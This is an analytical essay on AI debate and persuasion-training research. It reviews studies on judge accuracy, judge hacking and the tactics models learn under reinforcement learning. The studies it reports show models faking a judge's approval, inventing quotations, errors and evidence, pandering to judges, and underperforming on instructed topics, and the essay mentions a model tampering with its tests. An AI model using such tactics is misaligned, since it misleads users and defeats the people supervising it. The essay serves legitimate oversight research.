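In the theory of debate, the honest side wins because it can expose its opponent's lies. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by varying what the judge could see. With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. With two consultants, one for each answer, accuracy was 72% when the judge scored them separately and the researchers combined the scores, and 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together. Debate, in which each side could also read and answer the other, reached 77%.

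Refutation can therefore explain at most the last two points, and perhaps not even those, because the debaters were trained differently from the consultants. Judges were as accurate with single-turn debates, in which the debaters couldn't reply to each other, as with two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues also found that extra rounds didn't improve accuracy, and that weaker judges became less accurate after the second round.

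One transcript shows why replies might be of little use. The debaters were asked why a family in a story is travelling. One argued that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quoted a character who expects "a good-sized community". The other argued that they are travelling to make money, and quoted the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he had made. Each then accused the other, in almost identical words, of misinterpreting the quotation. Both quotations were real, so the tool could not show who was right, and a judge who hadn't read the story had little reason to believe one accusation over the other.

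In terms of the earlier toy example, opponents in these debates probably had a low chance of exposing a misleading argument. The judge did better mainly because it could compare the evidence for two answers. A user could get some of that benefit by asking an assistant for the best case on each side, without a second model to argue against the first.

Having an opponent may have mattered more during training. By the end, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, though this varied so much between speeches that it was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed both models' speeches to GPT-4o, a judge neither had trained against. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with the new one (a correlation of 0.98), but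 for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. It looks as if the consultant had learned tricks that worked on one judge, while the debater had learned something more general.

For users, this is the most encouraging result in these experiments, because a model that habitually cites more of the source would be a better assistant. But Arnesen and colleagues measured this only in debates about stories, with a prompt that explained the rules and a judge that trusted quotations. They didn't test whether the model also cites more in conversation.

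### When the judge can see the whole problem

When a story is hidden from the judge, debaters can help by telling the judge what it says. In mathematics or programming, the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed solution, but must work out whether the solution is right. Arnesen and colleagues note that a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, which covered a wider range of tasks, reproduced the benefit of stronger debaters for reading comprehension but found much weaker effects on other tasks.

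In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps weak judges. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges from the same model family on programming problems and grid puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. The comparison condition had no critic, and the proposer defended its own solution rather than an assigned one.

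Debate improved judges' scores in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more of the wrong solutions. Approving wrong solutions during training would reward the model for flawed reasoning.

Debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. In one of the pairings where debate didn't help, having a critic apparently led the judge to do less of its own checking. It did so in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% when the transcript included one. Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two conditions from general ability, because there were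 only five pairings and those that benefited were also the most capable.

In Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic's first statement supplied nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no difference. The critic could agree with a good solution, so it didn't have to make up objections. It mostly erred by missing mistakes and rarely invented them. This suggests that a critic that isn't required to attack can give a judge much of what it needs. But the researchers didn't train on the verdicts, so the critic wasn't rewarded for misleading the judge.

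In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment measured proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's chosen solutions that are correct, rather than judge accuracy. Proposer accuracy is closer to what users care about, because a user of the finished model would receive those solutions. The two measures can differ because a judge that makes many mistakes can still push the proposer toward correct solutions on average.

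For each of 28 questions, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and had a weaker model judge them. It then calculated the effect of selecting the proposer's solutions more and more strongly for the judge's approval. On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a pattern known as judge hacking. On grid puzzles it raised accuracy by about 20 points, so relying on a weak judge alone doesn't always reduce accuracy. Adding a critic restored most of the lost accuracy on programming problems and also helped on formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles, but on proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate.

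Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference to the proposer's accuracy. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest added little in most settings. If this holds in real training, a developer could train the proposer against a fixed critic and never reward any model for attacking correct answers. The group warns that a stronger critic may become necessary once the proposer learns to beat the fixed one. With so few questions, the group could also have missed a small effect. A model in training might also learn a trick that works across many questions, which choosing among samples cannot reveal. Kenton and colleagues, who did run reinforcement learning, consider judge hacking the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players.

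### Reasoning or pleasing the audience

A debater can raise its win rate by giving better reasons or by saying what the judge wants to hear. On questions with a correct answer, the two are hard to separate because a competent judge wants to hear the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore used moral dilemmas and contested opinions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They repeatedly asked four models for their views, varying the wording, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answers were stable.

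When the prompt described the judge, the models often took the judge's side against their own views, but they rarely switched without that description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more readily in consultancy, where there is no opponent, than in debate, while the two OpenAI models switched more readily in debate. So adding an opponent does not reliably prevent pandering. Even without debate training, the models adapted to an audience when the task was to persuade it, and a reward for winning could strengthen that tendency.

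Carro and colleagues argue that the models' greater success in defending their own views supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own views could also explain that success, which weakens the evidence. The judge was another model, told to stay objective, and it never played the character described to the debaters. It tended to pick the same side of a question whoever argued for it, and did so in about 85% of verdicts when both debaters wrote at the same time. If the debaters' views often matched the judge's, they would have won more often when defending those views, however sincerely or well they argued.

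In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) made persuasive styles compete by changing a model's prompts while leaving its weights fixed. They wrote 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception, and used them in debates about the reading-test stories. In each generation, they dropped the weaker half of each family, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. Prompts survived by winning debates in one condition, while in the other, pairs of prompts survived by helping the judge reach the correct answer.

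The prompts selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as the prompts selected for truth, and their performance dropped less between the training questions and the new ones. In one run, a prompt's rating for persuasiveness and its accuracy on new questions correlated at 0.89. That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it includes a family of prompts that Reedi and colleagues deliberately bred to debate badly, and very bad debaters can be expected to score low on both measures.

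In another run, the rationality prompts were the most successful for most of the 20 generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. This is weak evidence, because it comes from two generations of one run and the lead might have been temporary. Still, the result is what one would expect if honest argument wins at first and selection later favors prompts that exploit the judge's weaknesses. In that case, a short experiment would make debate look better than a long one would.

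### Correct verdicts and dishonest debaters

Judge accuracy measures the combined result of two debaters and a judge, not how either debater behaves. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues, one copy of the model always defended a wrong answer, even when the judge chose the right one.

Under the Elo formula, training can make judges more accurate while also making the model much better at arguing for falsehoods. Suppose that training raises a model's rating for correct answers from 100 to 450, and its rating for wrong answers from −100 to 150. The gap grows from 200 points to 300, so in debates between two copies of the model, the judge's accuracy rises from 76% to 85%. But when the trained model argues for the wrong answer against the untrained model, it wins 57% of debates, up from 24% before training. A user, who has at most their own knowledge to argue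 back with, is more like the untrained opponent than the trained one.

A verdict can also be right for a bad reason. In one of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, the task was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer guessed a formula that fits the sample case but does not hold in general. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a centre with two neighbours, where it gives 6, and found that 6 was correct. This left the judge leaning slightly towards the proposer. In a stronger critique, the critic tested the same case but falsely claimed that the answer was 4, which completely convinced the judge that the proposer was wrong.

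The true answer is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour. From there, each attempt to reach the other neighbour takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. So the formula does fail in this case, and the judge was right to reject it, but the winning critique also got the arithmetic wrong. A reward based on the verdict would have favoured the critique even though it confidently stated a wrong number. The error was probably unintentional, but the critic would have received the same reward for a number it had made up.

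Arnesen and colleagues trained one model for debate and another for consultancy, so their comparison doesn't show how a debate-trained model argues without an opponent, as it would with a user. Someone could test this fairly easily by running the model as a consultant before and after debate training and counting how often the judge accepts its wrong answers. If the number rose, the next step would be to check whether the model still used real quotations to persuade the judge.

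## What debaters learn to do under reinforcement learning

Best-of-N selection picks the most persuasive argument from those a model would already have written. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can lead it by small steps to tactics that the original model would almost never have tried. Kenton and colleagues give the fullest account of such training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both proposer and critic in debates on competition mathematics, with a smaller model whose weights were fixed as the judge.

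They compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In single-player training, the judge scored the proposer's solution without hearing from a critic. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which gives a rough ceiling on what a judge's rewards could achieve. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of each run a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

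### Why a reliable judge matters more than the peak

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with single-player training, against 77.3% with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap, meaning that debate covered 45% of the distance between the other two results:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

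This percentage is quite uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.85%. If the true ceiling were that low, the same two points would be about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent evidence.

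They consider the two extra points less important than what happened after the peak. In single-player training, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key would see only the reward and have no reason to stop. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so training for too long did little harm. Debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, so this advantage would matter a good deal in practice.

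Accuracy held up because the judge stayed reliable. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions it rejects. As a hypothetical example of how judge hacking affects this measure, suppose a proposer writes 100 solutions at each of two points in training, and 70 are correct each time.

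| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, out of 70 | 65 | 69 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Share of all solutions accepted (the proposer's reward) | 75% | 94% |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 74% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The proposer's reward has risen by 19 points, but its solutions are no better. The judge's MCC fell steadily in the real single-player runs but stayed stable for much longer in the debate runs.

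Part of this difference may come from slower training of the proposer. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A proposer that changes more slowly will take longer to learn how to fool the judge. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because debate reached a higher peak and then levelled off. Kenton and colleagues also matched proposers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in the same run. After about 40% of the training steps, neither side was clearly still improving. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which honest debaters forget how to catch lies.

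### The proposer without a critic

With no critic to object, the proposer learned to write parts of its solution in the voice of the judge or the critic, as if they had already approved it. It did this in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also stated its conclusions authoritatively, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it checked solutions only superficially. The judge's weights never changed, so something in the solutions must have led it to check less.

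Kenton and colleagues give an example about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer counted the 2⁷ = 128 sets of letters from 1 to 7 that might remain and assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore k + 2 possible orders, and the total over all the sets is 704. The proposer also wrote in its solution that the critic could find no flaw and that the judge followed the reasoning easily, and the real judge accepted 128.

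The proposer did not develop this habit of impersonation when a critic was present, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The difference supports the basic argument for debate, that an opponent makes misleading the judge less rewarding, but Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which tricks debate prevents or why. A person would probably notice if an assistant wrote its own examiner's approval. Unjustified confidence might mislead people more easily, as might the claim that a reasonable question makes no sense.

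Such tricks also seem to carry over easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. When the answer key determined the rewards, the model came to earn much higher rewards on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. When the judge determined them, this gap grew much less. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more readily than learning mathematics, perhaps because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. They warn that even a few exploitable prompts could therefore have outsized effects. This is evidence that persuasive tactics carry over between problems of one kind before one judge, but carrying over to conversations with people would be a much larger step.

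### The critic's tactics

Adding a critic moved some of the judge hacking from the proposer to the critic. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but late in training it rarely did. Some of its objections were good. In one debate, the proposer based its answer on a lower bound it had worked out for a quantity. The critic correctly pointed out that the quantity can never equal the bound, and the judge rejected the solution. Other objections were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These occasionally won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

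Kenton and colleagues also ran debates with a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under fifty words. This judge was easy to sway, and the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were nearly all about copying mistakes.

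Giving the proposer a rebuttal kept this judge's verdicts more reliable and brought the proposer's accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge. But the rebuttals also became more aggressive, with words in capitals and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues write that the model did not learn to do what they had hoped in these later turns.

All these results depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words per critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's replies grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's strength to the order of turns. The critic can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. The word limit reduces how much the critic can gain by overwhelming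 the judge, but it doesn't make the critic honest. It may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, which would rule out leaving the critic untrained to avoid these habits. In their preliminary experiments, critics with fixed weights produced results no better than single-player training. Debates that allowed draws did no better either. The best-of-N studies gave some support to leaving the critic untrained, because choosing the most damaging critiques added little.

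Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for honesty. They kept the proposer fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict, so the critic had to support correct solutions and attack wrong ones. The critic improved only slowly. A model rewarded just for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so fairly well, so recognising the truth wasn't the difficulty. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. They add that steering a judge to the truth seems harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. If so, rewarding a model for persuasion favours the less scrupulous skills even when honest persuasion would be rewarded equally.

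### Another team's runs

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work led by Wells, which also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Proposals became more accurate there too, but the critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, condemning solutions in harsh, emphatic language whether or not anything was wrong. In a longer version where the critic spoke last, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

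Proposals improved even though the judge got worse, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem, so what matters is how each attempt scores relative to the others. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives five times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions.

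The two teams draw different lessons partly because they emphasise different measures. Both wanted better proposals and got them. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's reliability, which stayed stable in their main debate runs but fell in the other team's.

Their set-ups also differed. The Wells team used a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on an established set of problems, most of which it could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to find, so bluffing may be its best chance of a reward. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, and about a quarter of their proposer's answers were wrong even when it was most accurate, so an honest critic had more mistakes to find. They also used more capable models, updated all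 the model's weights and kept critiques very short.

Without that last restriction, their own critic behaved much like the other team's, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. However, the unrestricted critic ruined the proposer's accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' runs but not in the others, and the set-ups differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) discusses both projects and concludes that debate training is promising but that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem. It proposes using panels of judges, which might help if the judges have different weaknesses.

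The risk to users depends on which kind of error the judge makes. In single-player training the judge accepts wrong answers, so the reward teaches the proposer to make them convincing. The critic in the Wells runs learned to make false objections convincing, because it was rewarded when the judge rejected right answers. A separate critic model could learn that skill without the proposer learning it, but in these runs the same model played both roles.

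### Too little training to learn from

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes an attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate, in which the critic estimates how likely each step of the proposer's argument is to be true. The debaters were small Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, and the questions were about the same reading-test stories that Khan and colleagues used. Each role had its own copy of the weights. Stronger commercial models checked the final claims.

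Neither side learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer's average reward stayed near or below zero, and its outputs hardly differed from the original model's. In one printed debate, the proposer's steps had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the critic's estimates stayed close to 50%.

The results mostly show a proposer that barely changed, although the abstract describes debaters that exploit the critic's weaknesses. The proposer received an update only once every five rounds, so at most 20 in a run of 100 rounds. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because a protocol can have an honest equilibrium that training never finds. This is a reasonable worry, but the small models, shallow debates and noisy checking that they list as limitations could also explain the result. They acknowledge that the result doesn't refute the protocol.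 It also can't show whether the protocol teaches honesty or manipulation, since the proposer learned almost nothing.

### When the prompt and the reward disagree

Kenton and colleagues used an "Honest Broker" prompt to warn some critics that misleading the judge would be a failure of their role. But by the end of training, these critics nitpicked and attacked in the same way as critics given the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, because the reward was the same.

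Training also led proposers to stop following instructions to deceive. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to write convincing solutions with a hidden mistake and a wrong final answer. At first the proposers followed this instruction clumsily, and one wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later they solved the problems instead, reaching a peak accuracy similar to that of normally prompted proposers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win.

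Training removed only the dishonesty that lost debates, so debate doesn't reliably correct dishonest models. With the weakened judge, critics told to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge kept believing them. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as usual.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues found another limit in similar self-play debates on multiple-choice questions. They began with a model they had trained to answer every question wrongly. During debate training, its prompt told it to keep giving bad answers on health questions, which made up about 14% of the questions, and to answer the rest normally. Accuracy recovered well on the other questions but much more slowly on health questions, because improvement on the other topics had almost stopped carrying over to health. Without the instruction, the improvement carried over nearly completely.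 The model wasn't cleverly resisting the training, since judges usually penalised its attempts to underperform. When health questions made up half of the training set, accuracy on both groups recovered at the same rate.

Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting. They think the instruction makes the model reason differently, so that what it learned elsewhere no longer applies. Asking it to write a haiku before answering health questions did not have the same effect, so a superficial difference between prompts is not enough to cause splitting.

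This finding could be good or bad for users. If a critic's prompt also triggers a separate line of reasoning, the model may not carry the bluffing it learns as a critic into ordinary conversations. But in that case, the honesty it learns as a proposer, under a prompt that warns of an opponent, may not carry over either. The experiment concerned wrong answers to test questions, so it shows that a learned behavior can stay tied to one kind of prompt, but not that this happens between debating and giving advice.

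### Whether to release the critic's weights

Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so they accept that the critic may lie as long as that answer is correct and aligned. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable if the critic's habits appear only when a prompt asks for a critic. But the same model also writes the proposer's answer, so those habits could carry over, and measuring its accuracy in maths would not show whether it had become more willing to bluff on other subjects.

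Deploying only the proposer's role therefore changes the model's prompt but not its weights. If a user doubts the first answer, the model might also reply the way it learned to in its rebuttals. In one debate printed by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about exponents. The critic had found no error and only asked the judge to check one step carefully. The proposer replied that the critic was misrepresenting its argument and that the criticism was baseless. A user who politely asked the model to check the same step would not want that reply, even though the mathematics was right.

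Developers with a strong enough judge can avoid some of this by leaving out the rebuttal, which brought no advantage in preliminary experiments with the normal judge. The proposer would then never be trained to defend its answers against criticism, and would learn to deal with objections only by writing better solutions.

Training the critic as a separate model would be a more thorough remedy, but it would take twice the memory in Kenton and colleagues' set-up. It might also improve training, since they suspect that the two roles interfere with each other. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*. They trained small models to cooperate on mathematics and programming, for example with one writing solutions and another sending them back for revision. They compared using one set of trained weights for all roles with giving each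 role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. An adapter takes far less memory than a second copy of the model.

Separate adapters learned faster and usually reached a higher peak, but their performance could decline afterwards when several copies of one role worked in parallel. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) also reports better final results from separate adapters, in a task where one role searches for information and the other writes the answer. A shared adapter was slightly ahead early on, perhaps because each role benefited from what the other learned.

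Zeng and colleagues also found that roles sharing weights can influence them unequally. In their shared runs, the role with much shorter outputs contributed more than its share to each update, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. A debate critic limited to 100 words might also have a disproportionate effect on a shared model, but its private reasoning can make its full output longer, and the effect depends on how the training software averages over words. None of these experiments involved opponents or examined how the models later talked to people.

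With separate weights, the proposer would still have an incentive to please the judge, and single-player training shows that this incentive can be enough to teach deception. The proposer would also lose any benefit from practising finding flaws.

Kenton and colleagues expect debate to improve a model's conduct outside the game, though they have not yet tested this. They argue mainly that mistakes in supervision can corrupt a model more broadly. A programming agent rewarded for tampering with its tests may learn that the ends justify the means in other tasks too. Debate reduces such mistakes in the proposer's rewards. It could well be safer for users than training against the same judge without a critic, which produced a model that faked the judge's approval in almost every answer. But by the same argument, rewarding the critic for invented quotations might corrupt it too, even if the developers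 regard its lies as part of the game.

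## Models rewarded for persuading with no opponent

Several groups have trained models to persuade a simulated juror, customer, voter or user, with no opponent to argue back. These experiments show which tactics models learn from a reward for persuasion alone, and whether they use those tactics in tasks they weren't trained on, but they don't test debate training itself.

### A prosecutor without a defence counsel

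In the Old Bailey study by Wei and colleagues, the most detailed of these experiments, a model prosecutor tries to convince a model juror that a defendant is guilty. The 1,221 cases date from 1674 to 1913, and each comes with a fixed list of evidence that only the prosecutor can see. The researchers trained on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. The prosecutor speaks three times, and after each speech the juror replies and states a probability of guilt.

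If μ₀ is the juror's probability before the first speech and μ₃ is the probability after the third, the reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where f is a score for following the required format. Nothing in the formula depends on honesty or on whether the defendant was really guilty. The researchers used two kinds of juror. The neutral juror starts at 0.5. The stubborn juror starts at 0.1, and its prompt tells it to discount rhetoric and demand overwhelming, corroborated proof.

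The prompts also tell the prosecutor to be honest, and they tell the juror that the prosecutor may withhold evidence but that whatever it reveals is always true. Because the juror has been told to trust every exhibit and has no list to check them against, inventing one is an unusually effective way for the prosecutor to earn reward.

To see how the prosecutor persuades, Wei and colleagues had a model audit its speeches for 42 strategies. They class 31 as acceptable, such as citing evidence or telling a story, and 11 as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The other seven coerce the listener, for example by dictating what the juror should believe or misstating the burden of proof. Invented evidence is fairly easy to identify because it is a specific new fact, such as a named witness or a document, that isn't on the evidence list.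 Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the audit's verdicts on misaligned strategies in 30 transcripts, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own.

The audit probably undercounts manipulation. The strategies it classifies as acceptable include appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and small cues that often work unconsciously. Some uses of these would count as manipulation under the definitions of El-Sayed and colleagues.

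### What the prosecutor learned

Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the eight-billion-parameter version. After training, a juror who started at 10% would end, on average, at about 96%. Over the same 100 training steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

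Fabrication was more common with the juror who was harder to convince. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B invented something in 73% of trials before the neutral juror and in nearly all trials before the stubborn one.

One case suggests why. A sailor named Charles Henley accused two men of inviting him to supper and stealing his bag of clothes, which a constable found under a bed in a locked room. The trained prosecutor's first speech relied mainly on the real evidence, and the juror's probability rose to 45%. The juror said the case still lacked an eyewitness or a confession. In its next speech, the prosecutor presented a confession, a note in one defendant's handwriting saying he had taken and hidden the clothes. It also described footage from a surveillance camera in a public house, at least half a century before such cameras existed. Neither item was on the list. The juror had asked for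 better proof, as a careful user might, and in doing so had shown the model what to invent.

Wei and colleagues also used 8,800 transcripts from the two models to study which strategies were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Some prompts allowed only one strategy, so the transcripts covered a wide range of behaviour. The researchers adjusted for the model, the prompt and the case, because a strong case can convince a juror however the prosecutor argues it. Misrepresenting real evidence, telling the juror what to believe and inventing facts were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief. Logical argument and anchoring, which means setting an early piece of information as a reference point, were also associated with a high final belief.

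Honest methods also worked, and the reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones. In the stolen bag case, a prosecutor trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies brought the stubborn juror to 82% by its second speech without inventing a witness or document. The associations don't prove that any one strategy caused the shifts, since a speech usually combines several.

They may also reflect how this particular juror responds to arguments. The juror answers with a number, so stating that the probability of guilt is over 90% might influence it more than it would a person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of arguments with records of whether people had changed their minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. An invented forensic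 report is a sign of credibility, so a model trained on people's reactions might learn to rely on other tactics.

### Whether the model recognised its inventions

Wei and colleagues call an invented fact deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if the model doesn't. To tell the two apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three points in training (the start, the middle and the end) and asked the model from each point whether the claims were true. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, the researchers replayed the trial to just before the model invented the claim, then had the judge interrupt and demand a truthful answer.

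The models accepted some of the inventions as true, which suggests that not all the inventions were deliberate. They made this mistake more often when returned to the role of prosecutor. Models from late in training were worse at recognising any given set of inventions, although the inventions from that stage were easier to recognise.

This test contained only false claims, so a model that had merely become more likely to answer "true" would also have seemed worse at spotting them. Also, a model that rejects a claim when asked about it may not have been checking its claims when it wrote the speech. An invented fact misleads users even if it was an honest mistake, but developers need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

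Teaching the models to recognise invented facts brought near-perfect accuracy but left misaligned strategies about as common as before, so failure to recognise inventions was probably not the main cause. Before persuasion training, listing the forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced their use by 6% in one model and 14% in the other. Fine-tuning on honest demonstrations helped more, but both effects faded as the models trained to persuade. One model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then cited a letter that didn't exist. The most effective remedy was to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the auditor found. After 200 steps, this had cut their use by 57% and 55% in the two models, or by 72% and about 60% when the models had first learned from another model's honest demonstrations. But with the penalty alone, training increased the shift in belief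 by only about a quarter, compared with at least three quarters without it. The penalty also reduced distortion less than it reduced coercion, perhaps because it counted each strategy only once per trial, so inventing more facts after the first did not increase it.

### From the courtroom to a house sale

The rise in invented facts carried over to the two roles that the models had not trained on, a house seller persuading a buyer to attend a viewing and a nutritionist persuading a patient to adopt ways to have more energy. The number of invented facts more than doubled for the larger model. Both roles give the model a persuasive task, so this is skill transfer, not propensity transfer.

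The models might also have invented more for a reason unrelated to persuasion. Training may have made them worse at keeping to the facts in any task, including a neutral summary of the evidence. They also became worse at recognising inventions, which fits this explanation. Comparing neutral summaries from before and after training would help to test it. If the models invented more there too, ordinary users would have reason to worry about their reliability, though this wouldn't show that the models had begun trying to persuade anyone.

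The tests also, in effect, gave the models only two new situations, with many small variations. The 211 house sales use the same five features, such as a garage or a quiet location. Each feature can be true, false or missing from the description, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the researchers dropped the 32 that had no true feature to advertise. The 28 nutrition cases use different selections of the same five statements about food, drink and exercise. In addition, every listener was a model. The largest model trained, with 14 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern in the trials, but it too was small by the standards of 2026.

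Like dishonesty, the restraint models learned from the penalty carried over to new persuasive tasks. Models that had lost reward for misaligned strategies in court used fewer of them when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, and coercion again fell more than distortion.

### Sales, votes and attention

A prosecutor facing a stubborn juror has an unusually strong incentive to invent evidence. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied more ordinary commercial and political incentives. El and Zou trained two eight-billion-parameter models to sell electronics, campaign for congressional candidates and write social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two messages from the same product description, biography or article, and 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winning message. In a second version,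 the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

The two competing messages promoted the same product or candidate, and neither could include a rebuttal of the other, so the audience didn't see the case for a different choice. In the debates about stories, by contrast, judges benefited from comparing evidence for two different answers.

The table shows the share of messages that another model flagged before training and after the second version of it.

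| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: harmful encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

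Behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, but mostly by small amounts. El and Zou report the changes in relative terms, and their 40% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about four more misleading pitches among the 1,024 products in the test. In one of them, the model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The trained Qwen's pitches also sold barely better than the original model's, winning 50.5% of comparisons between the two.

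Llama's pitches sold better after training, and El and Zou confirmed this with real people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. So persuasiveness learned from a simulated audience can work on people.

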